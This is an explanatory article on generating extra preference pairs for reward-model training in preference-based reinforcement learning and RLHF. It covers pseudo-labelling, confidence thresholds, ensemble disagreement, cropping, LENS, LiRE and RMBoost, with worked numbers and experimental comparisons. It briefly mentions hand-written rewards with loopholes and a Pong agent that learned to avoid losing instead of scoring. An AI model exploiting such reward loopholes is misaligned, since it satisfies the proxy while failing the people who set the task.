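# Generating extra preference pairs for reward learning: selection by confidence and by uncertainty

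## Learning a reward from a small number of comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent when nobody can write the agent's goal as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that turns states into actions) until the total reward is high. This works well for games with a score, but badly for tasks where a hand-written reward tends to have loopholes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. In the preference-based approach, a person compares many pairs of examples of behaviour, and a reward function is fitted to the answers. Developers of language models use the same method, called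 reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a person comparing two responses to one prompt.

The person's time is the main limit on how many comparisons can be collected. Researchers have therefore tried to supplement a small set of human comparisons by creating more pairs, labelling them without the person, and keeping those whose labels seem reliable.

### From choices to a reward function

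The 2017 experiments ran a loop that later work builds on. The agent acts with its current policy, and a program cuts its behaviour into segments, which are short stretches of states and actions. The program shows a person two segments as video clips one to two seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. A neural network called the reward model learns to score preferred segments higher, and the policy trains on those scores as if they were rewards from the environment. Meanwhile, the agent keeps producing new behaviour to compare.

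Short clips are a compromise. Christiano and colleagues found that a longer clip helped more per comparison but less per frame, and Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) add in *PAWS* that people do not judge long trajectories reliably. When whole segments are compared, a label constrains only the total score of each segment, so many ways of dividing that total among the steps fit the label equally well. Most methods still train the policy on the step-by-step values.

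The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of segment A. The margin is m = R(A) − R(B), and the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

The last expression is the sigmoid function of the margin. It equals 0.5 when the two scores are the same and approaches 1 as A pulls ahead, much as a difference in Elo ratings predicts the result of a chess game. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B and 0.5 for a tie, the loss on one pair is

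loss = −y ln P(A over B) − (1 − y) ln P(B over A).

Suppose a reward model gives the three steps of segment A rewards of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and those of segment B rewards of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The totals are 2.0 and 0.8, so the margin is 1.2, and the model's probability that a person prefers A is the sigmoid of 1.2, or 0.7685. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.7685, or 0.26. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.2315, or 1.46. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is P(A over B) − y, where y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. The slope is therefore −0.23 in the first case and +0.77 in the second, more than three times as large when the label contradicts the model's prediction. If the model already gives A a probability of 0.99 and the person chooses A, the slope is only −0.01, so the label changes the model very little.

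Comparisons do not fully determine the reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every step does not change the margin between segments of equal length, and *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a comparison shows which segment is better but not the scale of the true reward. Margins are also an unreliable sign of certainty, because once a reward model ranks all its labelled pairs correctly, further training can lower the loss by increasing every margin. Christiano and colleagues normalised their rewards and assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 0.95.

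The mathematics is almost the same for language models. A single score for a response, given its prompt, replaces the sum over steps. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, uses the same sigmoid and loss.

### What a comparison costs

How scarce labels are depends on what the person has to look at. The contractors in the 2017 experiments answered an average query in three to five seconds, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing, and concluded that further savings on labels already brought diminishing returns. That seems fair for one-second clips of a simulated robot. It is a slight problem for later research, much of which measures its savings on such clips, because the economic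 case for saving labels depends on comparisons that take longer.

Text takes longer to compare than robot clips. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how to simulate individual raters, timed 21 evaluators on 100 items from each of two datasets and found a mean of 56 to 57 seconds per judgment. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) measured 419 seconds for a plain choice between two long answers to deliberately difficult queries. At these rates, a thousand comparisons take about 16 hours with the *PERSONAJUDGE* items and 116 hours with the long answers, compared with about an hour for robot clips. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) quotes five to ten minutes and $10 to $30 per comparison for expert labour. Those figures come from earlier papers, but the measured 419 seconds falls within the range of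 times.

Companies usually buy human preference data in bulk. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and might deliver its data over six weeks, and that many new teams skip human data altogether. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, still call the cost of preference labels the dominant bottleneck in aligning language models.

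Budgets in control experiments are small by comparison. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) allowed 100 or 1,000 queries for simulated walking and running, and 400 to 10,000 for robot-arm tasks. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) built 2,000 preference pairs per robot-arm task. *OPRIDE* (2026) used only ten queries.

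### Pseudo-labels and two kinds of uncertainty

A pseudo-label is a preference label predicted by the reward model rather than given by a person. Park and colleagues brought pseudo-labeling from image classification to preference-based reinforcement learning. For the pair above, the pseudo-label is "A is better".

Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own pseudo-label, which is 0.77 here. It rises with the size of the margin. A confidence of 0.99 requires a margin of about 4.6, and 0.999 requires about 6.9.

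An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same human labels from different random starting points, sometimes with each member trained on a different resample of the data. For language models, the members are often small networks on top of one shared model, since full copies would take much more memory and compute. Ensemble disagreement is the spread of the members' predictions. The 2017 experiments used it to choose which pairs to show the person. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which its three predictors varied most. This made performance worse in some tasks. Filters for pseudo-labels instead keep the pairs on which the members agree.

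Confidence and disagreement are easy to confuse because a reward model can be uncertain for two different reasons. It may have been trained on too few labels relevant to the pair (epistemic uncertainty), or the two options may be so close that a person could choose either (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. The following invented predictions from a three-member ensemble show the difference.

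| Situation | Predicted probability that A is better | Mean | Standard deviation | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference, enough data | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Near tie, enough data | 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Too little data | 0.05, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Entropy here is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which peaks at 0.693 when p is 0.5. The entropy of the mean prediction splits into two parts, as an appendix to *RewardUQ* sets out:

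entropy of the mean = average entropy of the members + a remainder due to their disagreement.

The remainder is almost zero for the near tie, while the split is 0.36 plus 0.33 for the pair with too little data. These two cases can't be told apart from a single reward model's output of 0.50.

A filter that requires high confidence from the ensemble's mean rejects both doubtful pairs, but one that requires only low disagreement accepts the near tie, whose label is hardly better than a coin toss. Singhal and colleagues address this by excluding any pair whose average entropy exceeds 0.6, the entropy of a single model's prediction of about 0.29 or 0.71. Their rule would drop the near tie and keep the pair with too little data, which is the one worth showing to a person.

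The members may also all agree on the wrong preference, as *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) warns. This could plausibly happen because they learned from the same few labels. The first row of the table could be such a case, and a reader couldn't tell from its numbers.

Papers use the term "uncertainty" loosely. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, groups ensemble variance and the entropy of a single predictor under "uncertainty-based" sampling. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) separates the two, treating one model's entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance across an ensemble as epistemic uncertainty, and finds that they complement each other. From here on, "uncertainty" means ensemble disagreement unless otherwise specified.

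### The four steps of adding pairs

Methods that add preference pairs all make candidate pairs, label each one, select which to keep, and then retrain the reward model or the policy on the enlarged set.

Candidate pairs are very easy to generate in simulated control, because any two of the many segments in an agent's memory of past behaviour form a pair. A thousand segments give 499,500 candidates. A method may then select pairs using a threshold on confidence, disagreement or both. During retraining, a weight often sets how much an added pair counts relative to a human-labelled one.

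Most of the difficulty is in the second step. If a person supplies the labels, each one costs money, so selection has to come before labelling and should favour pairs that will teach the model something. Labels from the reward model are free, so selection can come afterwards, but the model then risks training on its own mistakes. To avoid this, Singhal and colleagues use these pseudo-labels to train only the policy, not the ensemble.

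### Scripted teachers and test tasks

Experiments on simulated control usually use a scripted teacher instead of people. This is a program that adds up the task's true reward over each segment and labels the segment with the higher total as preferred. The true reward is hidden from the agent but available to the researchers, so they can measure performance exactly and check how many pseudo-labels are correct.

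People don't judge pairs perfectly, so Lee and colleagues built scripted teachers with particular faults. One chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Others skip pairs in which neither segment is good, declare ties, or give more weight to the end of a segment. The two algorithms they tested handled ties and skipped pairs fairly well but often did poorly when labels could be wrong. This is a concern for pseudo-labelling, which is bound to add some wrong labels.

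Tests with a perfect scripted teacher can overstate how well a method works with human labels. In the 2017 robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on the simulated Ant robot, where human feedback clearly did better, apparently because the instructions asked raters to favour an upright robot. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often matched scripted feedback that used 40% fewer labels. A perfect teacher also gives a definite answer when two total rewards differ by only a thousandth, so a pseudo-label that gets such a pair wrong counts as an error, even though it would teach the reward model almost nothing false about the task.

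Two sets of simulated tasks recur in this research. The DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) has locomotion tasks, such as making a walker, a cheetah or a four-legged robot move forward, and researchers report the true reward that the agent earns. Meta-World has 50 robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a window, and researchers usually report the share of attempts that succeed. D4RL is a collection of recorded behaviour for research on learning without further interaction with the environment. Researchers turn it into a preference problem by removing the rewards, as *OPRIDE* does with D4RL's AntMaze data.

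These choices depend on whether training is online or offline. In online training, the agent keeps acting while it learns, so the pool of segments changes along with the policy and the reward model must adapt. Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all their labels at the start and the agent kept acting and learning afterwards. In the game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless volleys.

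In offline training, candidate pairs can come only from the recorded dataset, so they depend on what it contains. Each Meta-World dataset in *OPRIDE* holds 1,000 trajectories. Fifty come from a scripted expert policy with added noise, and the other 950 come from a version of that policy that acts at random 80% of the time. If two trajectories are drawn blindly from such a dataset, both will come from the mostly random policy about nine times in ten.

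## Where the extra pairs and their labels come from

A reward model can't learn from a new pair until the pair has a label. If no person looks at the pair, the label can come from four sources.

| Source of the label | How the pair arises | When the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | A program alters both members of a labelled pair | The alteration changes which member is better |
| Implied | A program reads the pair off a ranking built from a person's answers | The person made a mistake, or has preferences that do not form a ranking |
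| By construction | A generator makes one member better or worse on purpose | The generator does not manage it |
| Predicted | A program draws two unlabelled items and the reward model picks one | The reward model picks the wrong one |

### Altering a pair and keeping its label

A person who prefers one clip of a walking robot to another would probably still prefer it if both clips started a moment later. Park and colleagues based temporal cropping on this idea. In their 2022 experiments, the program took a labelled pair of 60-step segments and drew one random length between 45 and 55 steps, then a separate starting point for each segment. It cut both segments to the new length and kept the label. The lengths have to match because the reward model compares sums over steps, and a longer segment could get a higher sum just by having more steps. One labelled pair has 1,441 possible crops, but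 any two of them share at least half of each original segment.

Park and colleagues compared cropping with two alterations borrowed from ordinary reinforcement learning, using 100 queries on Walker-walk, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk. Random scaling, which multiplies the states in a segment by a number between 0.8 and 1.2, helped the agent, but cropping helped more. Gaussian noise, which adds a random offset to the states, left the agent worse off than no alteration. Adding scaling or noise to cropping brought no further gain. A likely reason is that a crop contains only states the robot passed through, while noise can produce combinations of joint angles and speeds that never occur. The comparison covered one task with five runs per method, so the ranking of the three is suggestive at best.

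Walking is also an easier case for cropping than pressing a button, because one second of walking looks much like the next. Suppose arm A moves slowly but presses the button on its last step, while arm B moves a little faster and never presses it. A earns 0.4 for each of its first 59 steps and 10 for the press, a total of 33.6. B earns 0.5 for each of 60 steps, a total of 30, so A is better. If a crop cuts both to 50 steps and leaves out the press, A earns 20 and B earns 25, but the cropped pair still has the label "A is better". With the lengths above, every crop includes the middle 30 steps, but only about one in ten includes the last step. Raters who give extra weight to the end of a clip, like one of Lee and colleagues' scripted teachers, would make such reversals more common. Still, cropping also helped on two robot-arm tasks, opening a window and hammering, so the reversals there can't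 have been frequent enough to cancel the benefit.

Text is hard to crop because removing a response's opening sentence usually makes the response worse. A program can instead paraphrase the text, or leave it unchanged and alter the numbers that represent it. Tao, Du and Li (2025) take the second approach in *Limited Preference Data?* with a method called LENS, which works on embeddings. An embedding here is the list of 4,096 numbers in the last layer of a language model after it has processed a prompt and a response.

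LENS first trains a variational autoencoder made of two small networks. The encoder compresses each embedding into a bell-shaped distribution over 16 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding from a sample of that distribution. The training loss favours accurate rebuilding, keeps the distributions close to a standard normal one, and pushes those of preferred and rejected responses apart. To make new pairs, LENS adds a little Gaussian noise to the 16 numbers of each response, keeps the likeliest noisy versions and decodes them into new embeddings. It then pairs variants of preferred responses with variants of rejected ones and keeps the original labels. The reward model is a small network that takes embeddings as input, so LENS doesn't generate any new text. This saves a great deal of computing, but nobody can read a new pair to check it.

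Tao and colleagues prove a limit on how much the noise can shrink the margin. With high probability,

new margin ≥ old margin − 2L(Kt + ε)^α,

where the best reward function of the chosen type measures both margins. The term t grows with the noise, and ε is the largest error the autoencoder makes in rebuilding an embedding. The constants L, K and α describe how sharply the scores and the decoded embeddings can change when their inputs change a little. If the old margin is larger than the subtracted term, the label is safe. A near tie has no such protection. To see what happens in practice, Tao and colleagues used a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs as a substitute for the best one. The new pairs kept 93.9% of the original orderings, and the average margin fell from 2.86 to 2.64. About one inherited label in sixteen was therefore wrong by that measure.

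The LENS paper also includes a proof that the added pairs reduce the reward model's error once the original set has more than about 66 pairs, but one of the last steps reverses an inequality by mistake. With the paper's own estimates of the constants, the correct condition is fewer than about 66 pairs. The case for LENS therefore rests on the margin bound and the experiments, which show gains with original sets of 100 to 50,000 pairs.

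The main experiments started from 1,000 pairs. Each trained reward model chose the best of 16 responses to a prompt, and a separate, stronger reward model scored its choice. On HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, the average score rose from 1.43 without extra data to 2.20 with eight times as much data. The best competing method, which trained on newly written responses, reached 1.93. A reward model trained on more than 100,000 pairs had labelled those responses, so poor labels are unlikely to explain the gap. Generating the extra data took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 for the competing method, and used a generator with half a million parameters rather than eight billion.

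Adding noise directly to the embeddings, without the autoencoder, barely helped (1.46 at eight times the data), much as plain noise had failed on Walker-walk. The amount of noise also mattered. With four times the data, a noise variance of 0.01 scored 1.96. A variance of 0.001 produced near copies of the originals and scored 1.63, and a variance of 1 distorted the embeddings so much that the score fell to 1.51.

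### Reading pairs off a ranking

If a person prefers A to B and B to C, we can reasonably assume, without asking, that they also prefer A to C. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used this property, called transitivity, to get many labels from each answer. Their method, LiRE, keeps a ranked list of segments and adds new ones by binary insertion. The person compares a new segment with the one in the middle of the list. Depending on the answer, the program moves to the middle of the upper or lower half and asks again, until only one position is left. If the person calls two segments equal, the new segment takes the other's position and the search stops. Every pair in the finished list then has a label.

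Without ties, placing the k-th segment takes at most log₂ k comparisons, rounded up. For example, the second segment takes one comparison, and each of the last 36 in a list of 100 takes at most seven. The total for 100 segments is at most 573 comparisons, and the list yields 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 labelled pairs, or more than eight per answer. The drawback is that these pairs cover only 100 segments, while using the 573 answers on separate pairs would have covered 1,146.

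Choi and colleagues limited each list to 100 answers. Because ties ended many searches early, a typical list held about 47 segments on roughly nine levels and gave about 1,130 pairs.

A ranked list also contains some information about how strong a preference is. Separate comparisons of A with B and of C with D don't show which preference is stronger. A reward model trained on all three pairs from the ranking A, B, C tends to learn a larger difference in reward between A and C than between A and B.

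It is slightly hard to tell how much of LiRE's success is due to the list, because the method also changes the formula that turns scores into probabilities. It replaces the exponential formula with P = R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)), where the scores are always positive. Choi and colleagues tested the two changes separately with 500 answers from a scripted teacher. On a task in which a robot arm closes a box, separate pairs and the usual formula gave a success rate of 10%. The list alone raised it to 23%, the new formula alone to 11%, and both together to 52%. When they trained the reward models for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300, the list with the usual formula reached 83%, against 32% for separate pairs. So the list seems to help on its own, at least on this task.

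A wrong answer can spoil many labels in a list, but only one in a set of separate pairs. Suppose a list holds 99 segments and the new one is better than all of them. The search starts at the 50th, and the person mistakenly ranks the new segment below it, so the search continues in the lower half. Even if every later answer is correct, the new segment ends up just below the 50th, and its labels against the 50 segments above it are all wrong. Correct answers can then spread the error. If the next search starts at the misplaced segment, a fairly good segment will rightly lose to it and end up in the lower half as well.

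Yet LiRE handled mistakes better than this example suggests. When Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the answers at random, LiRE's success rate fell less than that of training on separate pairs with the same new formula. On a lever-pulling task, LiRE with 30% of answers wrong did better than separate pairs with none wrong. Perhaps the many correct pairs that involve each segment outweigh the wrong ones. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) also favored sorting. It simulated several ways to choose comparisons, and a sorting algorithm gave the most accurate rankings. Choi and colleagues also tested LiRE with human answers, using 200 for each method. LiRE succeeded in 91% of attempts at pressing a button, against 43% for separate pairs. One of the paper's authors gave all the answers, so this is weak evidence about ordinary raters.

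*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that people's preferences are not always transitive. Someone may prefer a fast robot to a smooth one, a smooth one to a careful one, and a careful one to a fast one. No ranking can represent such a cycle, but neither can any reward model that gives each segment a single score, so this problem affects LiRE hardly more than the other methods here. A more practical limitation is that each question in a list depends on the previous answer, so several raters can't share the work on one list, though they could each build their own.

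### Choosing the label first

If the generator can follow instructions, the label can be chosen before the pair exists. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with language models. The model first writes one response to a prompt. The program then chooses a label, such as "the second response is worse", and gives the model the prompt, the first response and a list of qualities such as relevance, accuracy and completeness. The model selects a few of these qualities and writes a second response that is worse in those respects. If the task is to summarize a Reddit post, for example, the model could leave out a main point and get a detail wrong.

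The usual alternative at the time was to sample two responses and have a strong language model judge which was better. Shen and colleagues argued that a language model makes more mistakes when comparing two finished texts on several qualities than when making one text better or worse in a stated way. Their results with a small reward model, Gemini-Nano-1, fit this argument. The table shows the percentage of test preferences that the reward model predicted correctly on three public datasets.

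| Training data | Question answering | General requests | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 63.7 | 79.7 | 74.6 |
| Constructed pairs only | 61.3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| Original and constructed pairs | 68.0 | 90.2 | 77.3 |
| Original pairs and pairs with AI-judged labels | 61.3 | 76.2 | 73.8 |

Adding pairs with AI-judged labels made this reward model slightly worse than using the original data alone, while adding constructed pairs improved it on all three datasets. With the larger Gemini-Nano-2, the gains from constructed pairs shrank to roughly one to two points. Training on constructed pairs alone usually gave worse results than training on the original pairs, and using seven constructed pairs for each original pair lowered accuracy in a trial on the question-answering data.

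Deliberately spoiled responses are likely a problem because they differ from the responses a reward model later has to score. Shen and colleagues measure this mismatch by taking the probability of the second response given the instruction, the label and the first response, and dividing it by that response's probability given the prompt alone. A ratio of 1 means no mismatch. The median ratio was closer to 1 for *RMBoost* than for RLCD, an earlier method that writes both responses from scratch, one with a prompt for good responses and the other with a prompt for bad ones.

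They also added an optional check, in which a language model judges each finished pair and the program drops the pair if the judgment contradicts the chosen label. The check removed about a quarter of the pairs. Without it, scores fell by 0.6 points on question answering and 1.2 on general requests, but did not fall on summaries. Since judging finished pairs was the weaker way of labelling them, many of the dropped pairs may well have had correct labels.

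In robotics, knowing which policy produced each segment can be enough to label a pair. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* trained one policy to handle the larger of two cubes and another to handle the smaller, then marked segments from the first as preferred to segments from the second. *PRIMT* (2025) is closer to the approach used for text. A language model identifies the few steps that made a trajectory preferred, and the method alters those steps and pairs the altered copy with the original. A language model then checks that the copy is worse. Because the two trajectories are otherwise the same, the pair directs the reward model to the decisive steps, which a crop can remove.

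### Letting the reward model label the pair

If the reward model supplies the label, any two segments can form an extra pair. Suppose a person has labelled 100 pairs, and no segment appears in more than one of them. The 200 segments form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible pairs, so 19,800 are unlabelled. Transitivity cannot label any of these, because it needs labelled pairs that share a segment, but the reward model can label them all in moments.

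In online training, the agent's record of its past behaviour, called a replay buffer, provides a larger supply of pairs. Park and colleagues drew random pairs from it, 10 or 100 for every human-labelled pair depending on the budget, and had the reward model label them. All behaviour in the buffer took place in the simulator, so only the label can be wrong. But the buffer is limited to what the agent's past policies did, and in offline training the recorded data is fixed.

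Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *LEASE* by generating new behaviour offline. They trained a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and let the current policy act inside it. The reward model then labelled pairs of these simulated runs. Such runs can show what the current policy would do in situations that the recorded data covers poorly.

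A dynamics model uses each predicted state as the input for its next prediction, so small errors accumulate. After enough steps, a simulated arm may be moving in ways no real arm could. The reward model then has to label behaviour unlike anything in its human-labelled pairs, where its labels are probably least reliable. Pairs from a replay buffer are realistic but, unlike simulated pairs, may not match the current policy.

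Methods that get their labels from other sources also use filters, but the filters do not depend on the reward model's predictions. LENS keeps the most likely embeddings, and the check in *RMBoost* uses a separate language model. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) labels pairs of robot segments by how far each advances the task and drops a pair if the two progress scores are close.

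Filtering such labels by the reward model's confidence in them would usually be a mistake. Their information comes from outside the reward model, so a label that contradicts the model's prediction may be the one needed to correct it.

A pseudo-label always agrees with the reward model that produced it, so training on it widens the margin that the model already predicts, even if a person would have chosen the other member of the pair. Without another human answer, the only clues to whether the label is right are the reward model's confidence and the disagreement within an ensemble.

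## Keeping only the pairs the reward model is confident about

SURF, which Park and colleagues published in 2022, keeps a pseudo-label if the reward model's confidence in it is high enough. It changes only how the reward model trains. The agent learns by PEBBLE, a preference-based method from 2021. In PEBBLE, the agent first explores with a built-in reward for reaching varied states, unrelated to the task, so that the first clips shown to the teacher differ from one another. PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards of all stored behaviour whenever the reward model changes.

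The teacher compares pairs in sessions, for example ten pairs at a time up to a total of 100. The program chooses these pairs because an ensemble of three reward models disagrees on them, and it draws the unlabelled pairs at random. The reward model then trains in many small steps, each of which works as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of human-labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled pairs.
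2. The reward model predicts which segment of each unlabelled pair is better, and this prediction becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The program drops every unlabelled pair whose confidence does not exceed the threshold.
4. It crops the segments of all the other pairs and keeps their labels.
5. It adds up the losses on the human-labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs and adjusts the reward model to lower the total.

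Since the predictions are new at every step, a pair that fails early in training may pass later, and its pseudo-label may even change. The combined objective is

loss = average of L over human-labelled pairs + λ × average over unlabelled pairs of (L if c > τ, otherwise 0).

L is the cross-entropy loss on the cropped pair, c is the confidence before cropping, τ is the threshold, and λ is a weight that Park and colleagues set to 1. They used a threshold of 0.999 for Window Open, Sweep Into and Cheetah, and 0.99 for the other tasks. Both terms are averages, so drawing four unlabelled pairs for each labelled one makes the second term less noisy but doesn't give it more weight. Rejected pairs count as zero in the average, so a stricter threshold makes the second term smaller.

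### What the threshold selects

Confidence is the sigmoid of the margin, so it exceeds τ exactly when the margin exceeds ln(τ / (1 − τ)). The table gives this margin for four thresholds, along with the average lead per step, which is the margin divided by the 60 steps of an uncropped SURF segment.

| Threshold | Margin required | Average lead per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.05 |
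| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.12 |

A pair passes only if the reward model predicts a large gap in quality. A pair comparing a walking robot with a fallen one will usually pass, while one comparing two slightly different ways of walking will not, so the selected pairs lack variety.

However, the gap only has to be large when summed over the whole segment. SURF limits the reward of each step to between −1 and 1, so a lead of 0.08 per step is only 4% of that range. Small errors can therefore add up to a confident label. If the reward model overrates a posture in one segment by 0.08 at every step, and the two segments are otherwise equally good, that error alone is enough for the pair to pass the 0.99 threshold.

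The threshold also doesn't correspond to a fixed level of accuracy. Suppose two reward models rank every pair identically, but the second gives scores twice as large. A margin of 2.5 in the first model is a margin of 5 in the second, so the confidence rises from 0.92 to 0.993 even though the two models are equally accurate. This is one reason thresholds differ so much between applications. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), which trains language models, tried 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and 0.60 usually gave the best results.

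### What a confident pair can teach

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is the predicted probability minus the label, and its size determines how strongly a pair affects the margin. A pseudo-label always agrees with the prediction, so the slope for a pair with confidence c has size 1 − c. The confidence filter therefore keeps the pairs that individually have the least effect. For an uncropped pair that passes a confidence threshold of 0.99, the size of the slope is below 0.01, and for one that passes a threshold of 0.999, it is below 0.001. A human label that contradicts a prediction of 0.99 gives a slope of size 0.99, about a hundred times as large as a pseudo-label gives at the same confidence.

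Cropping changes this, because the program chooses the pseudo-label before the crop and computes the loss after it. Take a pair with a margin of 5, which has a confidence of 0.993 and a pull of 0.007. If the lead is spread evenly over 60 steps, a crop to 50 steps reduces the margin to 4.2 and raises the pull to 0.015. If most of the lead instead comes from a stumble in the worse segment, and the crop removes the stumble, the margin might fall to 1. The pull would then be 0.27, forty times as strong as before. Training would push the reward model to prefer the same segment based on other differences. The model may learn to recognise the unsteady steps that came before the stumble, which would be useful, or it may pick up an irrelevant difference.

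Pseudo-labels also helped in SURF's experiments without cropping, so their small gradients must have some cumulative effect. One explanation is that human labels also produce small gradients once the reward model has fitted them. A human-labelled pair that the model predicts correctly with a probability of 0.99 produces no larger a gradient than a pseudo-labelled pair at the same confidence. Park and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so updates can remain sizeable even when every gradient is small. With only 100 human labels, the reward model could fit them quickly, and the unlabelled pairs would then have a real influence on what it learns next.

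Park and colleagues describe the effect as entropy minimisation, meaning that training pushes predictions on unlabelled data away from 0.5. Predictions for the added pairs are already far from 0.5. But the reward model uses the same weights for all pairs, so widening the margins of the added pairs also changes its predictions for similar pairs below the threshold, some of which then pass it.

The model's learning from these pairs depends on which behaviours tend to occur together in the unlabelled data. Suppose the human labels have taught it that an upright robot is better than a fallen one, and upright robots in the replay buffer also tend to move forward. Scoring forward movement higher then widens the margins of many confident pairs, so the model may learn to reward it without any label about speed. This is correct for a walking task, but if the upright robots in the buffer mostly stood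 still, the model could learn to reward standing still in the same way.

### The original experiments

Park and colleagues tested SURF on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and three locomotion tasks from DMControl, with five runs each and a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. On every task, SURF did better than PEBBLE with the same number of answers. On four of the arm tasks, it matched an agent trained directly on the true reward.

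SURF's best-known result is on Window Open, which it solved with 400 answers. PEBBLE did much worse with 400 and needed 2,500 to match it. The 2,500 figure comes from the original PEBBLE paper rather than from testing PEBBLE at several budgets alongside SURF, so the sixfold reduction is only approximate.

Park and colleagues tested the two parts of the method, pseudo-labelling and cropping, by adding them to PEBBLE one at a time. They used Walker-walk with 100 answers, Window Open with 400 and Hammer with 10,000. Each part helped by itself on all three tasks, and the combination worked best.

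They also varied the number of answers on Walker-walk from 50 to 400. SURF was better throughout, but its lead was largest at 50 and 100. This is slightly surprising, because a reward model trained on so few answers should make the worst pseudo-labels. Liu and colleagues found in their *LEASE* experiments that predictions became more accurate with more labelled pairs. Perhaps 50 answers are enough for the model to tell good walking from very bad walking, and few other kinds of pairs pass the filter.

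The other settings mattered less, at least on Walker-walk with 100 answers. Thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 gave similar results, but performance dropped at 0.95. Park and colleagues suggest that preferences need a higher threshold than image classification, where 0.95 is common, because a preference has only two possible outcomes. More wrong pseudo-labels could explain the drop, but a pair admitted at 0.95 can also have five times as much influence on the reward model's training as one admitted at 0.99. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it measured how well the robot walked, not how many pseudo-labels were wrong. Using seven unlabelled pairs per labelled pair instead of four made performance slightly worse, perhaps because the reward model overfitted to the unlabelled data.

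The loss weight λ mattered more than the other settings. When the agent saw camera images instead of joint positions, Park and colleagues lowered λ to 0.1 for two of the three locomotion tasks. With that change, 200 answers were enough for the agent to match one trained on the true reward in Walker-walk.

### SURF in later comparisons

These results are from 2022, and later researchers have mostly used SURF as a baseline. Several tested it with a teacher that makes mistakes, and the results were much less favourable.

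In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reversed the scripted teacher's answers at five error rates of up to 30%. They ran each method ten times per task. The table shows the average reward for the locomotion tasks and the average success rate for the arm tasks, taken over all five error rates.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 | 211 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 341 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 126 |
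| Button Press | 50% | 43% |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 16% |
| Hammer | 26% | 11% |

SURF was worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks, although the differences on Button Press and Sweep Into were small compared with the variation between runs and error rates. Cheng and colleagues concluded that methods designed to save feedback rely too heavily on its quality. The feedback budgets may also have put SURF at a disadvantage, since the Walker runs had 500 or 1,000 answers and SURF's largest gains had come with 50 or 100. A larger budget would explain a smaller advantage over PEBBLE, but not why SURF scored less than a third as high on Walker.

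Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied more realistic mistakes, such as errors that are more likely when two segments look alike. They compared four methods on Cheetah and reported that SURF "often performs the worst". They suspect that its pseudo-labels amplify the teacher's errors. Even with 10% of answers reversed at random, SURF scored 396 on Cheetah, compared with 635 for PEBBLE. On Walker, SURF scored 716 and PEBBLE 864 with 10% reversed, and SURF scored 93 and PEBBLE 535 with 30% reversed.

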